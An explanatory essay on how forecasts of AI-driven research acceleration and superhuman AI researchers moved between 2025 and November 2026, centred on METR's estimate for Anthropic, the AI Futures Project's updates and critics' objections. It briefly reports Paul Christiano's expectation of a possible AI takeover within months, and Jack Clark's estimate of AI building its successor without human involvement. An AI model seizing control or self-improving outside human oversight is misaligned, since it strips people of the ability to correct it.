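In September Anthropic again found no sustained doubling caused by AI, while its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Both findings are compatible with METR's result, because METR's doubling covers all causes together. The factor for AI alone is about 1.7, which is between 1.5 and 2.

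In an essay that month, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was and made a more fundamental objection. He argued that the rate of progress had not kept rising, and that AI would have to contribute several times more to its own development to sustain an acceleration. He read models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. He had also tried to convert Anthropic's internal score for Mythos Preview to the public index, which was sensible because a company may tune its models to the benchmarks it uses itself.

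METR's assessment weakens Naam's argument about the recent past, since it used unreleased models he couldn't have known about. It doesn't refute the rest of his argument, because a one-off rise in the pace would produce the same single slope for the year after October 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' work also supports the direction of Naam's point about the strength of the loop. They found the loop too weak to sustain itself, though by a factor of less than 2 on their figures.

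After the report appeared, McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised an analysis from Anthropic in the following weeks. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Mowshowitz agreed with the central estimate and was surprised mainly that so many people hadn't expected it. Brinsa was more troubled that outsiders saw so little of the evidence, and saw it so late, because a model can spend months helping to build its successor before the public knows the model exists.

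### Acceleration before full automation

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still a smaller part. McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If METR is even roughly right about the acceleration, AI research can improve AI noticeably faster even though no system can do a researcher's whole job, so step 3 of the argument has begun to matter before step 2 is complete. This fits Paul Christiano's view that acceleration will be gradual better than it fits Eliezer Yudkowsky's view.

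It also means that a laboratory can't judge the risk by asking only whether its models could replace a researcher. A company could truthfully report that none of them could while its research was already moving 1.7 times as fast. In May, METR had said that Anthropic's earlier risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

However, assistance becomes less effective at speeding research up further. AI has to cut the time research takes by about 41% to make it 1.7 times as fast, and by 80% to make it 5 times as fast, the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical. Help with writing code and setting up experiments may be enough for the 41% reduction, but the larger one would also require help with choosing questions and deciding which results to believe, and shorter waits for experiments to finish.

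METR found some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part, and no clear evidence that limits on algorithms, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of those limits changed several times during the 11 weeks, and it says it isn't confident in this conclusion. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue.

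## 2025 to November 2026: how forecasts moved and why

METR's estimate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast changed several prominent forecasts within days. The estimate was evidence about speed, whereas the argument of June 2024 had mostly been about generality. Between June 2024 and the estimate's release, the forecasters behind the best-known short timeline moved their dates from the late 2020s to around 2030 or later, and then back to 2027. Little of that movement came from new evidence about generality.

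### How *AI 2027* links its milestones

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented a month-by-month scenario set mainly in 2027, the year Leopold Aschenbrenner had also picked. In the outline given in the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, AI agents spread by 2026, AI takes over all coding in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion follows late that year.

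The forecast behind the story gives each milestone an acceleration factor, which here covers progress in algorithms only.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of a company's best engineer, faster and at lower cost | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than the best human's | 250 |
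| Artificial superintelligence | Every intellectual task better than the best human | 2,000 |

The forecasters date each milestone by estimating how long people without AI would need to reach it from the previous one, then dividing by the factor. They thought people would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. If the factor rises steadily from 5 to 25 during that period, the work takes about five months. If it rose only from 2 to 5, the work would take about 16 months. The factors are judgements, and an error in one shifts every later date.

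The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Many readers nonetheless took 2027 as their central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, writes in its own *AI 2027* that it put less probability on "soon" than the AI Futures team did.

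### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo has stated his forecast often enough to show the whole movement, although the milestone changed along the way.

| When he gave it | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AGI | Median of 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median of 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | Median at the end of 2029 |
| Late 2025 | Not specified | "Around 2030" |
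| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

His main reason for the first delay was an argument by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, which estimates when AI will reach top scores on research benchmarks and then adds time for the gaps between those benchmarks and real work. By late 2025 he was saying that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. In a post quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, he wrote, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and added that they had since become a bit longer still.

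In December 2025 the group published a new model. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a commentary by 一色 in the Japanese trade press, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for an AI that automates coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. The commentary attributes the delay to the new model's treatment of shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. None of these reasons is a finding that LLMs can't reason generally, and reasoning models were improving quickly on tests of unfamiliar problems while the dates moved back.

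### Hours of human work

By then, many forecasters were relying less on reasoning benchmarks than on METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task, *t* is how long the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. With a horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.86 (invented numbers), the agent succeeds at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of fifty-hour tasks. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which may be only a few minutes.

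*Automating AI Research* (2026), an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, uses the series as one of its main pieces of evidence.

| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew 180-fold, which is one doubling every 4.7 months or so.

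METR's time horizon is easier to use in forecasts than an ARC score. ARC bears directly on whether a model can handle a new puzzle, but nobody knows what share of a researcher's job a score of 90% corresponds to. The horizon is measured in hours of human work, which can be compared with the length of a researcher's tasks. Clark points out that much of an AI researcher's day consists of tasks that take a few hours, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, and these now fall within the horizon. The trend was also steady enough to extrapolate, while scores on reasoning tests jumped and then hit their maximum. However, the horizon doesn't show how general a model's abilities are, because a long routine task raises it as much as a long unfamiliar one, and METR's tasks all come with clear instructions.

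In 2026 METR's tasks became too short to reliably measure the time horizons of the strongest models. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. When a model completes nearly every task, that length is beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. In May METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said any measurement above that length was unreliable with its existing tasks. It had already changed its statistical method in March, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

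The growth rate was also uncertain. METR's January 2026 table showed a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated about four months. Starting from 12 hours, a year of growth would reach about 200 hours at the first rate and 96 at the second. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought a forecast of 100 hours by the end of 2026 wasn't unreasonable. The existing tasks couldn't confirm or refute it, so forecasters needed another measure of speed, which METR's assessment of Anthropic provided.

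### The November update

Five days after METR published that assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that every member of the AI Futures team now expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks would arrive before 2028.

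They say METR's report contributed more to the change than any other source. They calculate that a factor of 1.7 in November 2026 is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the chance of a factor that high by November was less than 4% under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. Lifland's median date for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

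The update uses several methods to date the milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up that comes with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
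| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them draw on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data about itself. If either is wrong, several rows will be too.

The last row also deserves caution. The group's model simulates the future thousands of times, drawing uncertain quantities at random. Filtering keeps the runs in which AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, and in half of those a superhuman researcher arrives by February 2027. Three months earlier, the group had thought such runs very unlikely. The surprise may mean that the model's structure is wrong, which would make its unusual runs a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues look for reasons why the model failed but reach no firm conclusion.

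In the median surviving run, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher in September 2026. TasteVal's results on designing experiments are consistent with this, but the tests of choosing what to study are evidence against it.

The predicted dates also depend on where the true value falls in METR's range. When the group required its runs to match a factor of 1.2 in May as well, the dates became later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of the runs that match November alone. If METR's low case is right and Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3 times, the factor in October was still about 1.2, which is roughly where the update places Anthropic in May.

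### Was it AI, and would research be enough?

Karthik Tadepalli, who had modelled the efficiency and capability loops, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. He withdrew some of that support on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

One of Tadepalli's objections is that METR's finding about training compute left open whether the compute used for experiments had grown faster. He thinks Anthropic very probably gave its researchers more chips, since a company has good reason to do so when they become more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, experimental compute growing at twice its usual rate speeds up overall progress 1.24 times. But METR's estimate already allows for a factor of 1.2 from causes other than AI, so extra chips would substantially reduce AI's share only if they grew even faster or came on top of other causes,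 such as hiring.

His objection to the staff reports is stronger. Anthropic's employees had estimated speed-ups of up to 12 times, and Tadepalli's own earlier analysis had used 7. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher 7 times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best models. He doubts that its staff would agree. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, which makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

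Multiplying that by the 1.24 from extra compute gives a pace of about 1.4 times the old one, well short of double. So either Anthropic's staff got much more out of AI than OpenAI's did, or other causes mattered more than METR thought, or the pace hadn't doubled. Tadepalli expects the real gain from AI was somewhat higher than the survey implies. He also cites Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models had caught up with its rivals' public models. If better internal models determined which laboratory led, a laboratory with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind.

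His remaining objection concerns what happens after AI research is automated. The AI Futures model assumes that automated researchers will go on to build AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with long timelines often deny this, because AI may need data from medicine, law or management that AI research can't supply. METR's report covers well-specified tasks and doesn't address this step.

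Zvi Mowshowitz accepted METR's central estimate but not the AI Futures date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly below 50%, and says he would be surprised if there were still none at the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows down. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that acceleration would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so even specialists who took the feedback loop seriously had guessed low.

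### Clark and the question of creativity

Jack Clark had already changed his forecast date before METR's report, for a different reason. In May 2026 he estimated at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He put the chance for 2027 at 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

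Clark thought AI could already do most, perhaps all, of the engineering in AI development. He left open whether it could have original ideas. In one project, mathematicians directed a Gemini model at around 700 of Paul Erdős's problems and got 13 solutions, one of which they considered mildly interesting. He also found it slightly discouraging that, ten years later, people still used a single Go move by DeepMind's AlphaGo as the standard example of machine insight. But he argued that AI advances mainly through making systems larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, so an uncreative AI could still improve itself, only more slowly.

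In October Clark wrote that full recursive self-improvement was now "more likely" to become possible in 2027; he had previously favoured 2028. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* gives his reasons as TasteVal's three-month doubling time and new mathematical results that looked creative. Both reasons concern what AI can do, so they are closer to the old question of generality than the AI Futures team's reasons were.

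The evidence is weaker than a one-year change in the forecast suggests. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) gives a range of 1.7 to 5 months for that doubling time and notes that no model had to train a successor. Clark also gave no new probability for his date, so it is unclear whether he thinks 2027 is more likely than not. He works for a company that benefits if people believe him, although he called his May forecast reluctant.

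### Forecasts from larger groups

The larger surveys give much later dates, and all the figures here predate METR's report.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests in conversation, language, school mathematics and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a long adversarial conversation and tests of knowledge and coding, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
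| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May 2026 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, on the same condition |

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast, and between 1,800 and 1,900 people had answered each of the two questions. The forecasts are four years apart partly because one question requires a robot, which an automated AI researcher wouldn't need.

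The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. It asks when AGI will arrive, assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that it exists. The median panellist gave that condition an 80% chance of being met and, assuming it is met, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median date without the condition would be later than 2050.

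The definition is demanding, since a single occupation in which AI lags would delay the milestone, but that explains only part of the gap between these forecasts and Silicon Valley's. The AI Futures team gave roughly even odds before 2028 to AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, which is at least as hard, so the two groups also disagree about AI itself. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

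Alexander's forecast falls between these groups, although he helped write *AI 2027*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His main argument for the early dates is METR's time-horizon trend. His reasons for later dates include a flaw in LLMs that their present limits hide, a need for continual learning that notes can't meet, and a shortage of computing power from about 2028. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his understanding.

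In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Clark, published a joint paper on an intelligence explosion. According to press coverage that month, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Three working months are about 500 hours, so reaching that length from Opus 4.6's 12 hours would require a doubling roughly every five months, slower than the recent trend.

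For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes on parts of research, and finally runs the whole cycle. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more about unreleased systems, but they have also chosen to work where people expect AI to go far. The interviews can't separate these explanations. The sample also isn't representative, because 157 of the 182 people invited didn't take part and the team recruited some participants through others' recommendations.

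### What divides forecasters now

Lifland moved his median forecast about three years earlier because of a measurement of speed. He already expected LLMs to become good enough researchers, so more evidence of generality could hardly have changed his forecast that much. He and his colleagues now watch research judgement and how quickly it improves as AI takes over more of the work.

Tadepalli disagrees with him mainly about compute and about how much AI actually helps researchers. Generality becomes an issue again later, when Tadepalli asks whether an excellent AI researcher would soon lead to AI that is excellent at everything else. In 2024 the question was whether LLMs could do research at all, but for Tadepalli it is now whether skill at research, where experiments and scores are plentiful, carries over to work where they aren't.

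Yann LeCun still thinks the right question is the original one, whether language models can reason generally. In September 2026 he called LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Someone who agrees with him can accept every number in METR's report and still expect human-level AI to be far off, since Anthropic may be speeding up its work on a kind of system that will never be general. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts describes a narrower dispute among people who expect AI to automate research. They agree that research requires more than coding, but disagree about whether AI that automates coding could then produce the remaining skills.

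Forecasts also differ because some exclude the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures dates are conditional on no company or government slowing development substantially, and Mowshowitz says his dates would be later if one did. Suppose a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown strict enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 45%, so two people who agree completely about the technology can disagree about whether it is more likely than not to arrive that year if only one of them accounts for a slowdown.
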